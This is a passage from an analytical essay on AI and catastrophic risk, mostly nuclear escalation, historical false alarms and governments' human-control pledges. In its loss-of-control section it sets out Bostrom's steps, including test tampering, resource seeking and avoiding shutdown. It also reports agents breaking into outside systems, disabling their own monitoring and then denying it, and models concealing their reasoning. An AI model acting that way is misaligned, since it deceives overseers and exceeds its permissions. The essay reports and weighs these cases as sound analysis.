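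Scharre gives the example of a system that reports a 70 percent chance of attack. The system may offer reasons, but these may not reflect how it produced the number. Nobody can check the number against experience either, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to learn from. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to predict an American attack with a computer system that collected signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports, and much of the information they supplied was worthless.

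Geist and Lohn reply that human judgment suffers from the same lack of data. That is a fair answer to anyone who trusts generals more because of their experience, since no general has experience of nuclear war. But an AI's advice is still harder to inspect than a human adviser's. A leader can ask an adviser what would change their mind, and judge the answer after years of knowing them.

### No fear of death

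Deterrence works by threatening what leaders value, including their own lives. A machine has no life to lose and may have no concern for human lives. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson describes a fear that machines without empathy will relentlessly pursue goals people set in advance. He suggests the central risk may be the temptation to act confidently when caution is needed.

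In Scharre's version of the argument, the concern is AI's judgment. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and they will roughly understand this ambiguous instruction. He doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that language models already seem to know a great deal about the stakes of a nuclear crisis. Scharre conceded that they might judge well, but questioned how reliably they would do so. Researchers have begun to study this with war games in which language models play the leaders.

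Fear can restrain a leader, but a leader who fears that an enemy is about to strike also has a reason to strike first. A machine without that fear would not panic, but whether it showed restraint would depend on its goals and on how much weight it gave to human lives. If its only goal were to keep as many of its own side's missiles as possible from being destroyed on the ground, it might recommend launching them on a doubtful warning.

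### Whether armed forces would take these risks

Horowitz observes that many of these arguments depend on governments being careless. Armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. AI Frontiers points out that American law and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi also favor human control of nuclear decisions. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study by an American defense research organization, found that common fears about military AI did not account for the larger process surrounding any use of force. It judged the resulting risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire to be low.

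In 2019 Horowitz and his two colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to adopt machine learning, particularly for high-risk uses. That prediction is less reassuring now that Secretary Hegseth has set the 30-day target, in 2026, for adopting the newest commercial models, though it may still hold for nuclear weapons.

Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the danger would probably be greatest immediately after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Later, as people learned its limits and the technology improved, AI might make fewer errors than the people it replaced and so reduce the risk of war. A force that meets the 30-day target for adopting each new model may never get past the dangerous period.

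AI-controlled weapons probably won't kill millions by themselves in the next few years. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, conclude that drone swarms are unlikely to cause one soon because of their cost and production limits. They consider AI in or around nuclear forces much more dangerous. The military argument therefore depends on AI influencing a nuclear decision, either directly or through a conventional war that escalates. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about whether AI will do this. He finds logical arguments on both sides, and the case for danger is strongest where a government is insecure, rushed and using a barely tested system.

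### The argument for loss of control

The other argument needs no war and no military deployment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In outline it has five steps:

1. Developers train an AI system by rewarding measurable results, and the system comes to pursue something other than what they wanted. A programming agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with the tests.
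2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach after a shutdown. Whatever its goal, a system that plans well has a reason to seek those resources and to avoid being shut down.
3. AI systems become capable enough to act on these reasons successfully, partly because they speed up the research that improves them.
4. People fail to correct the system. They may not notice the problem, may be unable to reach every copy, or may depend on the system too much to switch it off.
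5. The system does something that kills millions of people, either because they are in its way or as a side effect.

None of these steps requires the AI to hate people or be conscious, but all of them have to hold. If each had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 33 percent. Much of the disagreement between informed people comes from modest differences in the probabilities they assign to several steps.

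Events in 2026 are relevant to the first two steps. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during internal testing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One of its agents breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that in most cases its models had worked around a restriction when they should have stopped.

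Two of OpenAI's cases come closer to the second step. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent but said it had no satisfying explanation. Persistence is a less alarming motive than self-protection, but either would leave people relying on weakened monitoring.

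In a November 2026 assessment, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also does not cover how fast the models are improving at vaguer tasks, such as running an organization or deceiving a government.

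AI systems may be getting harder to correct. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Developers have relied on this reasoning to notice bad intentions before a model acts, and the institute finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace it. These findings concern what models can do and do not show that models have bad intentions.

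### Small incidents and mass death

One objection is that the incidents did little harm. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the health portal breach minor, though "completely unacceptable", and Anthropic said the impact of its own cases was minimal. In every known case, people eventually found out and intervened. If these are the worst results of running large numbers of agents, ordinary security and better testing might be enough.

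Defenders of the argument reply that they would expect early failures to be harmless. The harm an agent can do depends on its abilities and access, and both are growing. Maas and colleagues note that current systems often achieve their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways, and think the problem is unlikely to get easier as systems become more capable. The three-month delay before Australia learned of the breach is also worrying, because a more harmful agent could do a great deal in that time. Still, the incidents support only the early steps of the argument. They are evidence that agents exceed their instructions, but very weak evidence that an agent could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

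Critics question most strongly how such incidents would lead to mass death. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complains that people who warn of human extinction are vague about how a language model would cause it. They mention a new biological weapon, or thousands of agents attacking vital infrastructure at once, but give no details. Biddle compares the break-ins to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and objects to treating them as signs of computers with bad intentions. For Biddle, the real near-disaster of 2026 came when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

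The comparison with a missile weakens the argument less than Biddle supposes, because the five steps do not require bad intentions. They can begin with a system that pursues a harmless goal past the limits people set for it. Biddle is right that details are missing. The usual reply is that nobody can predict the exact moves of a more capable opponent, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without being able to say how. But the beginner knows the rules of chess and the champion's record. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system trying to overcome human resistance, which would involve factories, armies and power supplies as well as computers. The reply is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the probability remains very uncertain.

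Expert opinion from before today's AI agents is only a partial guide. The RAND participants in 2017 dismissed malevolent AI destroying humanity with nuclear weapons as a Hollywood nightmare, and worried about more mundane failures. Geist and Lohn reported at the time that most AI experts did not think superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) was imminent. Some AI researchers now think there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction.

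### Misuse by people

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing what a malicious user wants. The clearest recent evidence comes from cyberattacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In early December, the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

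The British agency found nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. None came anywhere near killing millions of people, and it is hard to see how most cyberattacks could, unless they disabled power or water across whole countries for a long time.

A cyberattack or a forgery might do more harm by provoking someone else than it does directly. *Nuclear Deterrence* (Arms Control Today, 2023), a review of Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, discusses "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party tricks nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. AI could help a small group fake a leader's speech or corrupt the data a government is watching. The group would need no weapons of its own, but the trick would work only if leaders acted before checking the information.

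Biological weapons are a more direct route to mass death. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with the backing of some 30 governments, found that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The experts found it difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, still hold novices back.

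Misuse of AI still requires a person who intends harm, so it can count as a human danger. But AI could supply the skill that a group like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass death and one of them is able to. If AI raised that one to ten, the danger would be about ten times as great, even though nobody's intentions had changed.

That calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws before attackers do. AI will probably help defenders more against cyberattacks than against disease, because a company can sometimes repair its software within hours, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months even when the research goes well.

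## The case that the danger lies in people using AI

A third view is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war but will not start one itself. Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, argued this in a June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. He thinks researchers and governments spend too much effort on scenarios in which a machine decides to launch. He expects leaders to keep that decision for themselves and AI to change the conditions they decide under, through arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times.

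### Why leaders would keep the decision

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A machine with authority over nuclear weapons would have to withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. It would also have no data from past nuclear wars to learn from.

Singer gives more weight to his political reasons. Launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and he doubts that people confident enough to reach high office would let a machine make it. Voters would object too, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". He thinks authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power.

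Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. During the war with Iran, Iranian crews brought out hidden missiles and drones while American drones tried to find and destroy them, and faster software helps in that kind of search. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests are weak evidence about a country's most secret programs, but the finding is consistent with Beijing's wish to control operations from the center.

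Singer also thinks it is almost as unlikely that a leader would ask an AI for advice about a nuclear strike, which is harder to accept. A reader commenting on the essay imagines an adviser who knows more than any human and is always available, and asks whether a leader would really not consult it even as one adviser among many. Leaders also depend on briefings from staff who use AI themselves. A confident leader may well ignore an AI's objections, but confidence doesn't protect a leader from being misled by its agreement.

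### Arms racing

An arms race can leave both sides feeling less secure, because each side's gains alarm the other. In earlier races, a country could be well behind and still protect itself. Germany launched 17 capital ships, the largest warships of the time, between 1908 and 1912, while Britain launched 29. The German fleet still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States has about 3,700.

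Singer finds that policymakers think about AI differently, as a contest in which coming second means losing everything. Some fear that the leading country could get so far ahead that no other could ever catch up. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans had expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Governments are also unsure what they should race to do. Some analysts want the United States to build the most advanced models, while others want it to use existing ones more widely.

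Singer says only that fear of falling behind creates an environment "not conducive to peace". If that fear leads to war, it probably does so by prompting a preventive attack. A leader who expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage next year may prefer to fight this year. That comes close to the belief Jervis thought most dangerous, that war is coming anyway. But attacking a nuclear-armed rival still risks retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without either attacking the other. Arms racing is therefore better understood as making a crisis more dangerous than as causing war by itself.

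### Miscalculation

AI gives governments new ways to deceive each other. In war games, China has practiced how to "break intelligence", preparing for battles in which each side's AI distorts what the other perceives. AI-generated images have also spread during the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. According to Singer, American and Pakistani leaders, who have nuclear weapons at their disposal, have reacted to such images and shared them.

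Singer thinks overconfidence may be a greater risk than deception. Before 1914, many leaders believed that railroads and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, and this belief hastened the First World War. The new technology favored defenders, and the result was four years of trench warfare. Singer sees a similar belief today, that AI favors whoever strikes first.

Misjudging an enemy's strength is another danger. In the 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and later far more missiles, than the United States. Neither lead existed, but Singer says that both beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Governments can estimate the size of a rival's data centers but not how its AI software will perform in battle. They also hide their best systems, so nobody may know how two military AIs will interact until they are used against each other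 in a real conflict.

In these historical examples, people made mistakes without AI, so the examples support the case against human judgment at least as well as they support Singer's. To show that AI adds to the risk, he has to show that it makes such errors more frequent or harder to correct. His best evidence is that AI is hard to measure. Satellite photographs eventually helped disprove the missile gap, but a photograph can't show how well an enemy's software works.

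Singer also argued that nothing in the Iran war had supported the fears about AI and nuclear weapons that he criticizes. Three months later, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship, the kind of human error we would expect if his argument is right.

### Less time to decide

Singer's third mechanism concerns weapons more than advice. A boost-glide hypersonic weapon, such as Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 or America's Dark Eagle, rides a rocket to high speed and then maneuvers toward its target. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but defenders detect them later because they can steer around sensors and defenses. Singer says they use AI-enabled controls to do this. He estimates that leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack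 and weigh a response, and that a hypersonic weapon cuts this to less than ten.

Short deadlines are dangerous partly because groups tend to fixate on the first ideas anyone proposes. Many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered during the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and the officials had time to discard them. Singer would rather governments regulate hypersonic weapons than pursue measures to keep AI away from nuclear launch, which he considers symbolic.

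The loss of time may be smaller than he suggests. Infrared satellites can still see the rocket that launches a hypersonic weapon, so the delay mainly affects confirmation by ground radar and estimates of where the weapon will land. A president can also wait out the attack and retaliate afterward. AI adds to the risk in the marginal sense by helping to steer the missile, but this has little to do with leaders relying on machines, and a ban on AI in command systems would not affect it.

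### More information than a leader can absorb

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argue that an AI system could contribute to a nuclear war just by influencing what information leaders see and how much of it reaches them, even if it never launched a weapon, recommended a strike or intended harm. Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than anyone can take them in, and people under that pressure are more likely to fall back on quick, emotional judgments.

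Accurate information from AI can also be dangerous if it reaches a frightened person without the context needed to interpret it. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects that an enemy's mobile missile launchers are moving. A worried official who is unsure what this means suspects preparations.

Their main evidence is the survey of nearly 3,000 Americans about a fictional war with Iran. One group considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. In another group, 27.6 percent preferred a strike that would kill two million. Psychic numbing would explain why a death toll 20 times as high made so little difference. When the researchers then showed everyone both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, because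 the smaller strike now looked moderate.

Everyone in the survey had explicit casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate would not be enough to protect leaders from bad judgments. The result also suggests that whoever writes the list of options has considerable influence. Software that drafts strike plans could make a nuclear attack look reasonable just by placing a worse one beside it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure lists of responses that omit more creative solutions.

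But the survey did not involve AI. It supports the claim that people judge mass death badly even with accurate information, while the claim that AI will make this worse rests on argument. Respondents were also answering for the second time when they saw both strikes, which may explain some of the change. Slovic and Lin had earlier made much the same argument about social media, so part of the danger they describe existed before today's AI. A well-designed system could also help, for example by always including options short of nuclear use, but that would depend on its designers and on whether a leader under pressure used it as they intended.

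### What governments have promised

Both arguments assume that people will keep making the final decision. Governments have repeatedly promised this, though Singer suspects the promise was easy to make because no leader had considered anything else. If he is right, the promises are good evidence of what leaders want now, but they would do little to restrain a leader who wanted something different.

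The United States has put its promise into law. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section covers the steps that follow the decision, such as turning the launch keys, but does not limit how much AI may influence the decision itself. It contains no penalties or inspections, and a later Congress could repeal it.

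Congress also welcomed AI in early warning and communications. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, approves of this division in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, where AI supplies information and people give final authorization. Slovic and Lin argue that having AI supply the information may be dangerous even when people make the final decision.

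In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision itself, whereas section 1638 only assumes that a human makes it. But the statement lacks the legal force of a treaty and doesn't define human control, and one of the two leaders has since left office.

After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*), which leaves open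 which actions count as major and whether AI may act alone in smaller ones that could escalate. These details come from Bessent's remarks to CNBC, and neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made their own declarations. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording.

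| Country | What it has promised | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use (2026) | How much of the informing AI may do |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Which tasks require political control |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the US and UK) | Which actions are critical |
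| Russia | A "decisive role" for human judgment, overseen by the top leadership (2026) | What may happen once the leaders are dead |
| China | Ultimate human responsibility, and human control of all relevant weapons systems (2025) | AI in warning and advice |
| India | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons (2026) | AI in warning and advice |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control", which it urges all nuclear states to endorse | What the phrase requires |

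The joint American, British and French wording is the most demanding because it includes the information behind a decision. Read strictly, it would require a person to control any AI that interprets warning data, but a looser reading would let an officer glance at the AI's conclusion and pass it on. Russia opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. That position suits a government that wants to avoid restrictions, but the terms are vague.

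Since 2012, the Pentagon has defined "in the loop" to mean that a person must select and authorize a weapon's targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not have to wait for approval. The nuclear states have not agreed on these definitions or on any way to enforce their promises, and the Arms Control Association finds no active talks on either among the major ones. Lin acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) that verification would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change the software that controls them after the inspectors left.

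### Perimeter and the "dead hand"

Perimeter, the Soviet last-resort nuclear launch system, is the best historical evidence against Singer's premise. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked during the Cold War. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected one and the system found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. A person still decided whether to launch, but the machine determined when that person had the authority to decide.

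Singer's political argument does not cover this case well. A leader who refuses to share power can arrange for retaliation after their own death without giving up any of it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear authority to military officers in some circumstances. Leaders can therefore have great faith in their own judgment and still delegate the decision for times when they could not make it themselves. Perimeter may not conflict with Russia's promise of human control, as long as senior leaders activate it and an official decides whether to launch.

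Perimeter was a defensive system that could have calmed leaders, since they have less reason to hurry when they are sure of retaliation. But if its sensors and communications link failed together, someone in a bunker would have the power to launch based on a false report.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in War on the Rocks in 2019, arguing that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could destroy the American command system before anyone had time to respond. They share Singer's concern about lost time but reach the opposite conclusion. If he is right that leaders will soon have only a few minutes to decide, that is also a reason for governments to delegate the decision.

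Very few scholars support automating the use of nuclear weapons, and the case for it is weaker for the United States, which has hidden submarines, than for a country with a more vulnerable arsenal. Singer's premise is strongest for a first strike by a leader who has time to think, and weakest for retaliation by a government that fears it will not survive to give the order.

### Whether an automated threat works better

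Governments might also automate their weapons to make threats more believable. If one nuclear-armed state threatens another over a limited dispute, the target may assume the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would invite the threatening state's own destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but a climber who moves closer to the edge creates a real risk that both will fall. A machine that launches automatically could create a similar risk, since it would fire whatever the consequences, unless someone had programmed it not to.

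Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. In later versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignores the warning. In one, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will fire automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack.

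The first experiment, in 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who read both nuclear threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Effect of automation | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | Members of Parliament |
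|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO attacks | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| People are less willing to attack | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| Accidental nuclear use seems likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed attacking when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent with Putin in control and 39.1 percent with automation, a difference too small to be meaningful. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier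 to justify to voters.

Explicit threats had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first experiment, 35 percent of participants thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 percent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A government can make an explicit threat without building anything. The drawback is that explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

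Fear of accidents complicates the result further. Schwartz and Horowitz think it might encourage a target to give way. But giving way is worthwhile only if it makes the target safer. A simple way to express this is that a target should back down when

(p − a) × N > B

where p is the chance of nuclear use if it attacks, a is the chance of accidental use if it does not, N is the cost of a nuclear strike and B is the cost of backing down. In the first experiment, automation raised p and a by about the same amount. On those figures, NATO would gain no more safety by giving way to the machine than by giving way to Putin, unless Russia then switched the machine off. Participants were more willing to give way all the same, so they may have been reacting to the overall level of danger.

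Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is real but, judging by the responses of members of Parliament, somewhat limited. They do not recommend that any government act on it. They also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, but in a real crisis Russia would have to convince NATO that its machine would fire and that nobody in Moscow would turn it off at the last moment. Proving this would be about as hard as proving that a human is in control.

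## What past false alarms and crises show

Governments promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons because they assume this makes the weapons less likely to be used. The main evidence comes from close calls, and writers draw opposite lessons from them. Some describe frightened or badly informed people who nearly started a war, while others describe faulty machines that raised false alarms and sensible people who refused to believe them. Which account is right depends on what went wrong first in each case, what stopped it and how much time there was.

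### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended conventional air strikes. That best describes the first days of the crisis, since a majority favoured a naval blockade by the end of the week. The advisers also did not know that Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October, because American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

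Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing the blockade. He later offered privately to remove American missiles from Turkey and promised not to invade Cuba, and the Soviet Union withdrew its weapons. If he had ordered the air strikes, Soviet troops might have replied with the short-range nuclear weapons they had on the island. Their commanders were not eager to use them, and Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, thought that doing so would be "the beginning of the end".

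The closest call of the crisis may have happened at sea. On 27 October American forces were hunting B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. The submarine had to surface that night to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of its brigade, was on board, and in a 1997 speech (published in English by the National Security Archive, 2022) he described planes passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, searchlights, depth charges and more than 300 shells. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening.

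Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. By Arkhipov's account, the situation became clear after a couple of minutes.

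Popular accounts are more dramatic. The National Interest's *Exposed* repeats a version in which Arkhipov argued with Savitsky at length before the submarine surfaced. It adds that two other officers could normally have approved a launch together, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. Historians cannot settle the matter, because none of the men who said that Savitsky called for the torpedo witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did witness it, but he said only that the captain could have ordered an emergency dive, and he left out his own part. He was also trying to protect the navy's reputation. There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky briefly lost his judgment, but much weaker evidence that a single vote prevented a nuclear launch.

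### Missiles on American screens, 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a massive Soviet strike. A simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live system. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Officers dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

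After a four-month investigation of the November 1979 false alarm, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody has explained how the test software reached the live display.

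Accounts also differ on how far the alarm spread. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better information than later writers, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

The best-known story about these alarms may not be true. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that Odom woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm, one minute before Brzezinski intended to telephone the president. But the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Kimball places the calls in June 1980, when an alarm did come at night. Odom's notes, declassified in 2020, raise doubts about whether the calls happened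 at all.

The June 1980 alarms had a clearer cause. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer sent bomber crews to start their engines. The cause was a faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, in equipment that sent NORAD's data to other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers saw no missiles and could not see what the other posts were receiving.

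*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, found that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the June 1980 warning data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different numbers. The alert still lasted 33 minutes. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig reconstructs the delay. Fourteen minutes after the first reading, a Pentagon officer opened a conference, and ten minutes later he upgraded it to bring in senior commanders, although all the participants already thought the data were wrong. The upgrade led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command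 started its aircraft engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war and that people had corrected the machine. Podvig is less reassured because the officers had sensor data showing no attack but kept working through their checklists, which had no option for reporting that they distrusted the display. Hart and Goldwater are right that nobody took an irreversible step. But the officers' judgment shortened the alert very little, and checking the display against working sensors did the most to keep it harmless.

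That check was part of the design. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior officers, and none of the final kind, which includes the president. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been required to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After June 1980, new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

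Careful procedures also caught two smaller errors that March. On 5 March a computer mistook a simulated target for a real one, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly, sending out test data as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that the second test's organizers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open, so people recognized the error immediately. But more skepticism is not always safer. In his June report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real warning.

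### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched five missiles. Their sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the satellites and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He reported a false alarm. If the missiles had been real, they would have struck in perhaps 20 minutes.

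Petrov was unusually well placed to doubt the computer. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the warning system, which the Soviet Union had put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). An officer who knew less about the system's faults might have trusted it more.

Historians disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* claims that he ignored the warnings, did not inform his superiors and "averted a panicked retaliation". But by Petrov's own account he did call his superiors, and the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. Three further levels, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it. Skeptics add that Soviet forces were set up to retaliate only after nuclear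 explosions on Soviet territory, so a satellite warning could at most have led to a preliminary order to get ready.

Whether Petrov prevented a war therefore depends largely on Soviet doctrine. A CIA report described by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded that the Soviet Union did plan to launch on warning. American analysts could have been wrong, and even under that doctrine, Soviet leaders would not have had to act on a report of five missiles that radar could not detect. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but the claim that he alone saved the world assumes that several people after him would have failed to stop a launch.

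### Able Archer, 1983

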